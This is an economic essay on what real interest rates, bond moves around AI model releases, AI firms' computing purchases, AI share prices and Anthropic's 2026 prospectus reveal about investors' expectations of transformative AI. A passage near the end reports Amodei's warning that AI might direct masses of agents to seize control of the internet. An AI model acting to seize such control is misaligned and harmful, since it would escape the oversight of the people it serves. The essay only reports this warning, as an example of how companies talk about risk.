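When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, real rates were low. The 30-year US real yield had been below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or bonds were badly mispriced. If bonds were mispriced, people who expected AI soon could borrow at low rates to spend or give away the money, or could bet that rates would rise. They estimated the potential profit at $1 trillion or more in US government bonds alone. They thought investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, but presented their argument as one of several models people should consider.

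*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the argument from interest rates less cautiously, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But a one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect in the coming year, so it has little bearing on AGI in 2043. The paper also gives the 30-year rate, again 1.6%, which is more relevant but still doesn't rule out much. If the rate would have been 1% without AI, a yield of 1.6% is compatible with investors seeing about a 16% chance of being dead or extremely rich within 30 years.

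Real yields are now much higher.

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 (low) | Below −1% | Below 0% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Mid-July 2026 | – | 3.05% |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% |
| 3 December 2026 | 2.95% | – |

The July figure was the highest since the Treasury reintroduced 30-year TIPS in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). The November figures come from *US-Anleihen* (2026), on the German site Aktiencheck, and the December figure comes from Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

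Much besides beliefs about AI has changed since the end of 2022, so the rise in yields since then may have other causes. If only beliefs about AI had changed, the rise would imply that investors' chance of being dead or extremely rich had gone from zero to 12% within ten years and 37% within 30. Those numbers are fairly close to the LEAP experts' forecasts of AGI, which would be striking if AI were the cause.

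### What else raises real rates

Most of the obvious explanations for the 2026 rise in real yields have little to do with AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that TIPS yields rose sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs and after the war with Iran began. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the year's rise mostly to an inflation shock.

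Inflation raises the yields on inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) indirectly, by leading investors to expect that the Federal Reserve will keep interest rates high. It shouldn't raise them directly, because TIPS compensate for inflation. The prices of ordinary bonds and TIPS fit that explanation. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real yields. At an auction in November, the yield gap between the two kinds of ten-year bond implied average inflation of only 2.15%, the lowest at such an auction since January 2021 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). Traders also put the chance of a rate increase in December at about 95%.

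In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked for the causes of a rise in r\*, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Most estimates put r\* about one percentage point higher than in 2020. News about government deficits explained roughly a fifth of the rise, and r\* tended to fall around the release of new AI models. They call the rest of the rise a puzzle, but they suspect global causes because r\* seems to have risen in many countries. These could include Asian exporters and oil producers buying fewer Western bonds, investors wanting more compensation for inflation risk, or heavy spending on clean energy.

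AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting explosive growth or extinction. Companies that build data centres compete with governments and home buyers for savings. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February that he had modestly raised his estimate of long-run real rates because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, also expects AI to raise productivity, but he thinks it will hold down prices, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

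These other causes can easily hide the effect of beliefs about AI. *What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that changes in capital supply and demand lowered r∗ in advanced economies by about five percentage points over recent decades. A 20% chance of transformative AI within 30 years would raise it by less than one percentage point. Ten-year TIPS yielded 4.41% in January 2000, well above today's level, and economists do not attribute that yield to fear of AI.

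Halperin himself doesn't seem to think the rise reflects beliefs about transformative AI. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

### Why well-informed investors may not correct the price

Markets usually work because someone who knows that a price is wrong can make money by trading on it. But like Chivers with his puts, an investor who bets that AI will raise interest rates may be paid too late for the money to be useful.

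She could hope to sell her position before then, but the buyer would face the same problem. If an asset pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, whoever owns it on the last day gets nothing of value, so nobody should want to buy it the day before. Anyone who foresees this won't buy it the day before that, and so on back to the present. The asset is worth something only to people who expect to sell it to someone less far-sighted.

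An investor who expects transformative AI soon can usefully save less and spend more now, but even a billionaire would struggle to spend enough to affect world interest rates. Tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to change their plans to do that, so on this view bond yields reflect the expectations of people with pensions more than the judgement of the best-informed traders.

Chow and colleagues point out that even if consumers ignore the future, far-sighted financial markets can still price in AI. But this assumes far-sighted traders have a reason to act, and the objection is that they don't. A better reply is that rates may rise years before transformative AI arrives, as more people come to expect it. If the real yield on a single-payment 30-year bond rose from 3.2% to 5.2%, the bond would lose about 44% of its value, and someone who had sold it short would have time to enjoy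 the profit. Cowen's argument for buying puts also depends on a warning period like this. So the trade makes sense only for people who expect others to change their minds fairly soon, before transformative AI arrives.

Betting on higher rates would have worked well since 2022. A single-payment 30-year bond that yielded 1.6% at the end of that year has since lost about 29% of its value after inflation. But the profit doesn't show that a short seller was right about AI, because tariffs, war and Federal Reserve policy would have made the bet profitable anyway.

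Many investors who expect AGI soon also think money will still matter afterwards. They have a reason to trade, but they usually prefer AI shares. And if money keeps its value after AGI, the original reason for real rates to rise is weaker. Yields are informative about AI on the assumption that savings will hardly matter, but that assumption also discourages informed people from making the trades that would correct yields.

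### Savers who expect to lose out

Growth raises interest rates in the Ramsey rule because savers expect to be richer. If AI makes the economy richer but replaces most workers, many savers will expect to be poorer. Suppose the economy grows by 11% a year but a worker expects her own consumption to fall by 3% a year. With 1% impatience and γ at 1, she will lend at any real rate above −2%, because she needs savings for when she is poorer.

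Caleb Maresca, who also ran the simulated prediction markets, has built a model in which savers like her determine the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* quotes the paper's main results. AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6% a year to more than 20%. Bond yields at every maturity change little, and if anything fall, even when businesses adopt AI very quickly.

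According to The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, the result depends on people who live on their wages and can't buy risky assets. To protect themselves, they save as much as they can in safe assets such as bonds. But if shares returned over 20% a year more than bonds, anyone able to buy shares would want to switch. Many workers in rich countries do own some shares through their pensions, so rates should fall less than in the model.

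An earlier model of Maresca's has the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), the share of AI labor each household controls depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore compete to invest before then, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Lenders presumably demand such high rates because they could otherwise use the money to claim a bigger share of the AI economy. Maresca thinks the two models mark the ends of the possible range. If so, inferring an AI timeline from interest rates requires an assumption about who will own the AI.

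Chow and colleagues anticipated the problem of inequality in their 2023 post. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the people who expect to gain most should have the most influence on rates. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The second argument has some force against Maresca's later model, in which growth reaches only 11%. The first is harder to defend because the 2023 paper includes a type of model in which the interest rate is set by the saver who most wants to save, who could be a worker afraid of losing income, and the risks to that saver's income push the rate down.

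Uncertainty can lower rates even if everyone shares equally in the gains. If growth varies, the Ramsey rule gains another term:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ² × (variance of growth).

Let γ be 2 and impatience 1%. If people expect growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the real rate is 4.9%. If AI raises expected growth to 5% and the standard deviation to 20 points, the rate falls to 3%. It falls because people save more in case things go badly, even though they expect to be richer on average.

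People may also keep valuing extra money after they become rich. One objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) is that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable when it provides more of the same goods, but may not when it provides entirely new ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing, for example, has a good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could eliminate the effect of growth on interest rates. The same would happen if people cared only about how much they consume compared with others, since growth that made everyone richer together would leave them no better off. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

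### What today's yields can rule out

A yield is more useful for setting an upper limit on the probability investors give to transformative AI than for estimating it. To find the limit, we guess what the yield would be without AI and attribute everything above that to the chance that AI will kill us or make us extremely rich. The table does this with the latest yields: 2.58% for five years, 2.95% for ten and 3.19% for 30.

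| Assumed real yield without AI | Implied chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 9% | 29% |
| 1% | 7% | 17% | 47% |
| 0% | 12% | 25% | 61% |
| −1% | 16% | 32% | 71% |

The bottom row uses a figure close to the ten-year low of early 2022, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic, so the assumption is generous. Even then, the implied chance within ten years is only about a third. If most savers believed what Colbourn did when he made his first bet, that AGI was at most five years away and would probably kill everyone, real yields would be several times higher than they are.

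The 30-year yield rules out very little. It is compatible with a chance of transformative AI anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on the interest rate assumed without AI, and with a chance below 29% if that rate is 3%. People who still cite low interest rates as evidence that transformative AI is more than 30 years away are relying on yields from 2022.

These limits apply only if people expect AI to affect most savers in the same way, by either enriching or killing them. If savers expect AI to take their jobs and make a small group of owners rich, real rates could stay the same or fall, even if everyone expects this to happen within five years.

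## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

An event study measures how prices change around particular dates, which can partly separate the effect of AI on yields from the effects of tariffs, wars and Federal Reserve policy. If yields usually fall when a major AI model is released, and other news around those dates is as likely to raise yields as to lower them, the average change should mostly reflect the releases.

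*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US Treasury yields moved around AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around those dates, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a 30-year bond that makes a single payment, a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by about 3%.

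The direction of the movement is puzzling, because yields should have risen if investors took each new model as a sign that AI would soon make them rich or kill them.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi studied major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each of these labs had a top-five model in at least 47% of the sampled snapshots of the Arena ranking, and no other lab had one in more than 6%. Andrews and Farboodi chose releases over events such as earnings reports because a release mainly provides news about what AI can do. They studied Treasury bonds rather than shares because a bond's payments are fixed, while a share price also depends on the company's future profits.

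The study followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Starting early accounts for possible leaks, since outside testers sometimes see a model before the public does. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Windows this long overlap heavily. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell within nearly four windows. To separate the effects of different releases, Andrews and Farboodi ran a regression that estimates a typical effect for each day before and after a release. For example, 28 February 2025 came four trading days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one after GPT-4.5. The regression treats that day's change in yields as a typical fourth-day effect plus a typical first-day effect, plus the effects of other nearby releases. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change around a typical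 release. The method assumes every release has the same effect, which can't be quite right, and Andrews and Farboodi call the method an imperfect solution.

### Could it be chance?

Yields move every day, so any 30 dates will show some average change. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see whether the fall in yields around model releases was unusual. In the permutation test, they chose random trading days as imaginary release dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. The real fall is unusual if few of the random sets produced one as large.

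Random dates don't account for labs reacting to each other's releases, though. Google and OpenAI released models on consecutive days in January 2025, as xAI and Google did that November. To preserve any bunching in the dates, Andrews and Farboodi's time-shift test kept the real pattern of releases and shifted the yield history backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The test assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so they dropped eight of the 30 dates.

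The table gives the p-values from both tests.

| Bonds and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury, permutation | Below 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ten-year Treasury, time-shift | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| All maturities and TIPS, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All maturities and TIPS, time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |

The last two rows correct for the number of bonds tested, since one of a dozen might look unusual by chance. The fall over the shorter window is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that it lasted six weeks is weaker.

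The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in yields to the releases, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days earlier. Leaks may explain some of this, but a handful of testers could hardly move the Treasury market, and trading volumes around the releases were ordinary. Something else may have lowered yields shortly before several releases.

Stock returns provide separate evidence that releases contain news for investors. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares that usually move with AI news did better than other shares around 29 releases by leading developers, even in windows of two or three days. The effect was smaller for 36 releases by other developers. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price, but an index can stay flat while some of its companies gain and others lose.

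### Matching yields to the Metaculus date

A new model can disappoint people as well as impress them. To distinguish the two cases, Andrews and Farboodi compared the median date forecast on Metaculus's main AGI question 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases that brought the expected AGI date closer. Corrected for the number of bonds, the permutation test's p-values were 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.040 for the longer one. Yields changed little around the other 13 releases, where the p-values were 0.98 and 0.74.

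Larger changes in the forecast also tended to go with larger changes in yields. Andrews and Farboodi measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the releases by either change gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For ten-year TIPS, it was 0.61 over the shorter window, which is very unlikely to be chance, and 0.22 over the longer window, which could easily be chance.

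Bond traders and Metaculus forecasters therefore seem to react to some of the same news. This is mildly reassuring about both groups, because neither has an incentive to match the other. But both could be overreacting to the same impressive demonstration, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. It also doesn't show that traders changed their minds about when AGI will arrive, since a trader who has never thought about AGI might buy bonds after a strong release because she expects layoffs.

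Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the result depended on particular release dates or on other news. One concern was the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4. Dropping any single date made little difference. When they dropped two or three, yields still fell, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The falls at longer maturities remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. They also remained significant when the imaginary release dates were drawn only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

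The 2025 releases are close to a fresh test, because the main results in the September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only 2023 and 2024. Yields fell again around the nine 2025 releases that brought the expected AGI date closer, but nine events are too few for a precise estimate.

It is harder to explain why yields didn't rise around the 13 "bad" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were good news too, just less good. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "good" releases and 0.5 points around the "bad" ones. But that forecast has been above 95% since late 2023, so nearly all of the movement comes from earlier releases, and only two of those were "bad". The suggestion is plausible, but little evidence supports it. With only 13 events,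 the study could also have missed a modest rise.

### Open and closed models

The four labs in the study mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but can't download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Its sample has 23 open and 24 closed models, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields moved in opposite directions for the two types.

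| Change in 30-year yield by 15 trading days after release | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 basis points |
| TIPS | Down 7–10 basis points | Up 7–9 basis points |

When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the average effect was close to zero. The rise around open models is less certain than the result for closed models, because in some of his checks he couldn't distinguish it from the general trend in yields. The difference between open and closed models held up better.

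Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, and many are Chinese, but neither fact explained the difference. However, Björkegren tried several ways of dividing the releases, which makes it more likely that one would appear to matter by chance.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and releases that pushed it back. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. If strong open models raise yields and strong closed models lower them, mixing the two would hide any link with the forecast. Björkegren's estimates point in those directions when he separates open models from closed ones, but they are extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample and still found that yields fell around the "good" releases, though with less statistical significance. The evidence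 linking yields to the Metaculus date is therefore weaker than the evidence that yields fall around closed-model releases, which both studies found.

Improvements in AI alone don't easily explain how bond yields move when open models are released. Metaculus forecasts moved in much the same way around open and closed model releases, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how soon it will arrive.

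### Why good news about AI might lower yields

By the Ramsey rule, a fall in real yields means investors expect slower growth or less risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the real rates investors could lock in for lending that starts ten years from now fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. If each point of growth adds two points to the rate, a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual growth would explain the fall. So would a drop of 0.098 points in the annual chance that AI kills everyone or makes them so rich that money stops mattering.

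The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the changes add up to either a fall of 1.47 points in annual growth, which would turn 2% growth into about 0.5%, or a fall of 2.93 points in annual risk. The risk must then have started at 2.93% or higher, unless other news kept raising it between releases. But long-term real yields were only about 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without that risk investors would have had to be willing to lend at about −1.3%.

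A change in the chance of an extreme outcome also can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would become worthless to their owners in exactly the same futures. If the chance that money still matters rose from 80% to 81%, both should gain 1.25%. In fact ordinary long-term Treasuries gained more than TIPS of the same maturity, probably because investors also expected less inflation. (The evidence for this gap was only marginally significant.)

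Yields could also fall because faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, starts from official budget estimates. In those estimates, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade reduces government revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the reverse effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

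They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, which is now about $32 trillion. An extra 0.5 points would add $6.5 trillion, and debt in 2055 would be about 124% of GDP instead of 172%. These figures allow for growth pushing up real interest rates. Without that allowance, the gain from 0.1 points would be $2.5 trillion.

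Lustig and his co-authors estimate that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced in the 0.1 points, though they also give 101 for the same case. In the 17 releases they took from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. That fall would require investors to expect only about 0.01 points of extra growth per release, which is much easier to believe than the totals above. But the gain depends on Congress not spending the windfall. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the late-1990s surpluses within a few years.

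If new models made US debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. This doesn't settle the question, because a government that borrows in its own currency is more likely to let inflation erode its debts than to default, and default insurance doesn't cover inflation. The contrast between open and closed models is harder to explain if new models made debt safer. A free model that raises productivity should also raise tax revenue, but yields seem to have risen around open releases.

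More saving by the wealthy would fit that contrast better. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI takes over tasks that workers used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. Owners save more as they get richer, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate. The long-run rate in the model is

r = ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 0.5, the rate is 2.7%. If wealth then doubles, it falls to 2%. Closed models probably concentrate the gains among a few companies' shareholders, while open ones spread them more widely.

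But in Caballero's model, the interest rate rises while companies are investing heavily and is lower only once they have built the new capital. Yields on bonds that mature during the boom should therefore rise. Around the "good" releases, Andrews and Farboodi found close to the opposite, with TIPS yields falling most at the shortest maturities.

Workers who fear for their jobs could lower short-term yields as well, by saving more in safe assets, as in Maresca's model. PIMCO, which manages bond funds, favours a mixture of this explanation and the one based on government finances. It estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases comes from a lower term premium, the extra return that investors want for tying up money in long-term bonds. Either safer government finances or more saving by worried workers could lower that premium.

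These forces compete with the effects of borrowing to pay for AI. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how data-centre companies add to the supply of long-term bonds, which tends to raise yields. This should affect Treasuries most when investors see the companies' bonds as close substitutes for them. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (MSCI, 2026) notes that many of these bonds have paid more relative to Treasuries since autumn 2025, a sign that investors see the two as less similar.

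PIMCO's figures show that yields can fall around releases and still rise overall. PIMCO tracked the real rate for a five-year period starting five years ahead. On 43 release days since January 2023, that rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points. Over the whole period it rose by about 100, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days. AI could therefore appear to push rates up or down, depending on whether one looks at the whole period or only at the release days.

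### The same fall from opposite beliefs

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. In their September 2025 abstract, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls in yields as lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* took the study as evidence that markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had studied more releases and considered more explanations. They still found that yields fell, but now concluded that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

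A made-up example shows how the yield can fall by the same amount whether investors come to expect AGI earlier or later. Suppose investors see a new model and conclude that AGI will arrive five years sooner than they had thought. Higher expected growth adds 0.2 percentage points to the yield, but safer government debt and extra saving take off 0.3, so the yield falls by 0.1. Now suppose they conclude instead that AGI is further away. Lower expected growth takes off 0.2 points, while riskier government debt and less saving by the wealthy add back only 0.1, so the yield again falls by 0.1.

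We can't tell which happened without knowing the size of each effect, and nobody has measured them separately. The Metaculus split makes the first explanation more likely, because yields fell mainly when forecasters brought the AGI date closer. But that evidence about the date comes from people with no money at stake. The bond market moves suggest that investors thought the same news was worth trading on.

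## What AI companies' spending and share prices reveal

The companies that build AI see unreleased models every day, unlike most of the millions of savers whose plans bond yields reflect. The companies also spend enormous sums on chips and data centres that will be worth little if customers don't come. Their spending might therefore be a more credible forecast than anything their leaders say in interviews.

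In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues call this spending an implicit forecast by firms with "skin in the game". They put it at more than $300 billion a year for companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

But spending $300 billion a year can pay off without AGI. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return. Each year's purchases must then earn about $79 billion a year after running costs, and five years' worth must earn about $400 billion a year. That is about 0.8% of the world's wages, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts at about $50 trillion a year. If the companies now spend twice as much, they need to earn 1.6%. Good software that falls far short of AGI might earn that much.

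Companies may also spend because they fear a rival. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion would lose half its value if a competitor developed AGI and it had nothing to match. Spending $100 billion to prevent that loss is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of it is above about 7%. The spending shows that the company strongly wants to avoid the outcome, but very little about how likely it thinks the outcome is.

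Sarma and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They add that the firms with the boldest forecasts often spend the most, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. They also say that a few very rich companies may not have many other attractive investments. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some of Anthropic's competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking.

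### Why Anthropic bought less than its forecast suggested

In the same interview, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, meaning AI that can do intellectual work at the level of Nobel Prize winners. He gave about a 50% chance that it would take only one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying all the computing power it could, since AI like that would be worth trillions of dollars.

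Amodei answered mostly by pointing out that large corporate customers need time to approve a new tool, check its security and roll it out to thousands of staff. He thought the trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly as many as five. But Anthropic must reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them.

His example started from Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He said it would also go bankrupt if it bought that much and the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. So Anthropic bought enough computing to do well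 if demand was strong, and accepted that it would turn customers away if demand was even stronger.

Patel thought this sounded like someone who expected trillions in AI revenue to be ten years away. Amodei denied it, and a simple model shows how both his forecast and his caution could be sincere.

Suppose an AI company must order next year's computing today. Customers will use either $100 billion or $30 billion of it. Each $1 of computing they use brings in $1.50, and the company must also pay for whatever they don't use. It has $20 billion in reserves, and if it loses more than that, it goes bankrupt and its owners get nothing. If it survives, it is worth $400 billion, plus or minus the year's profit or loss. The company is 90% sure that customers will use $100 billion.

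| Computing ordered | Result if demand is large | Result if demand is small | Average value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $15 billion profit | $15 billion profit | $415 billion |
| $65 billion | $32.5 billion profit | $20 billion loss | $427 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion profit | Bankruptcy | $405 billion |

The company orders $65 billion, the most it can order and still survive weak demand. It would place the same order if it put the chance of large demand anywhere between 67% and 96%. An outsider who assumed it was buying for average expected demand would conclude that it put the chance at only 50%, because $65 billion is halfway between $30 billion and $100 billion.

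The company's reserves matter more than its belief over that whole range. With $55 billion in reserves, it could order the full $100 billion and survive the worst case while its confidence stayed at 90%. Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, so they can outspend Anthropic without expecting AGI any sooner.

### What happened to demand

Anthropic's caution left it short of computing power. In late 2025 it was reportedly planning for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026 and up to $70 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. By the end of October its annual revenue rate was $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The tenfold growth that Amodei had been afraid to plan for would have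 brought the rate to about $68 billion by then. Anthropic told investors that computing power, not a lack of buyers, limited its growth, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

Anyone who treated Anthropic's purchases as its forecast would therefore have underestimated demand. But demand for coding tools could grow this fast without a "country of geniuses," so the shortage doesn't show that Amodei's predicted date for one is right.

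Anthropic has since committed to far more computing, about $800 billion by Zvi's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The contracts differ widely in how soon the money is due. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes a deal to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or about $11 billion a year. Another, with SpaceX, runs into 2029 and costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Spending that much over the next three years makes sense only for a company that expects heavy demand soon. But Anthropic could expect that demand without any view about AGI, because it already had more customers than it could serve.

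In the model, a company orders more when its reserves grow or when it expects higher demand in the weak case. Both happened to Anthropic. By the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its existing revenue made a collapse to the old level less likely, so Amodei could have signed all these contracts without changing his AI timelines.

Epoch AI explains that Google and the chip designer Broadcom have agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-centre company, stops paying. Lenders are therefore willing to finance more computing than they would if they had only Anthropic's promise to pay. These guarantees are also costly signals, but Google and Broadcom profit from each additional system of Google's chips, so they might offer the guarantees even if their hopes for AI were modest.

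### When people buy AI shares as insurance

A company may expect more from AI than its spending suggests. Its share price can overstate investors' expectations, because households may buy AI shares in case AI takes their income. Chen's model of this hedging shows how large the effect could be.

Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the leap in AI and 32% after it, when total dividends are 50% higher. Each dollar of AI dividends therefore grows to $3.20, and each dollar of other dividends to $1.20. A dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the leap, so the household values the $3.20 from AI shares at about $10 and the $1.20 from other shares at about $4. As a result, even a small chance of the leap noticeably raises the price of AI shares.

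| Chance of the leap each year | Price of AI shares per $1 of dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of dividends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 | 1.4 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 | 2.0 |

Suppose an outsider sees AI shares selling at twice the price of others but ignores their value as insurance. She keeps the rest of the model but assumes that a dollar is worth the same to investors after the leap as before. To explain the price, she needs the chance of a leap to be about 4% a year. She would conclude that investors see a 34% chance of the leap within ten years, when they actually see a 10% chance.

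If households shared fully in the gains, the same 1% chance would make AI shares only about 4% more expensive than others. Extinction risk reduces the premium much less. If a fifth of leaps killed everyone, AI shares would still cost 1.7 times as much as others.

These numbers depend heavily on how much the household fears poverty, and Chen's evidence from real markets is only suggestive. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but some of that gap reflects higher profits. A better test would be whether people whose jobs AI threatens own more AI shares than equally rich people whose jobs are safe.

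Unlike the households in the model, real households got the chance in November 2026 to invest in one of the private companies that stand to gain most.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 19 November Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to list on a stock exchange. Before listing, it published a prospectus, which US law requires of companies selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, so a lie in it could cost Anthropic far more than a lie in an interview.

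That makes the prospectus very good evidence about Anthropic's revenue, cash and contracts, but much less useful as a forecast of AI. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to mention every danger but no reason to say how likely each one is. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The article also quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, on how common such long lists are.

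Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports two statements that show how Anthropic's legal and public language differ. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In September, Amodei had warned that AI might be able to direct a mass of agents to seize control of the whole internet within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months. His warning will look wrong if no AI can do this by September 2027. Anthropic could be sued over the statement in the prospectus, but that statement tells us less about the company's timeline, because it has no deadline and would be accurate whether Anthropic's lawyers put the chance at 1% or 60%.

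Anthropic did make a prediction about growth, but only the safest one, that it would slow. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the company as saying, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so growth could slow enormously and still make Anthropic the largest company in the world.

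Companies usually leave numerical forecasts out of a first prospectus because the legal protection US law gives many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial share sales. Investors had still heard a forecast of $190-200 billion for Anthropic's 2028 revenue. In August, CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026) cited two people who knew the company's finances. By contrast, Amodei had told Patel that he found it hard to imagine that the AI industry wouldn't have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

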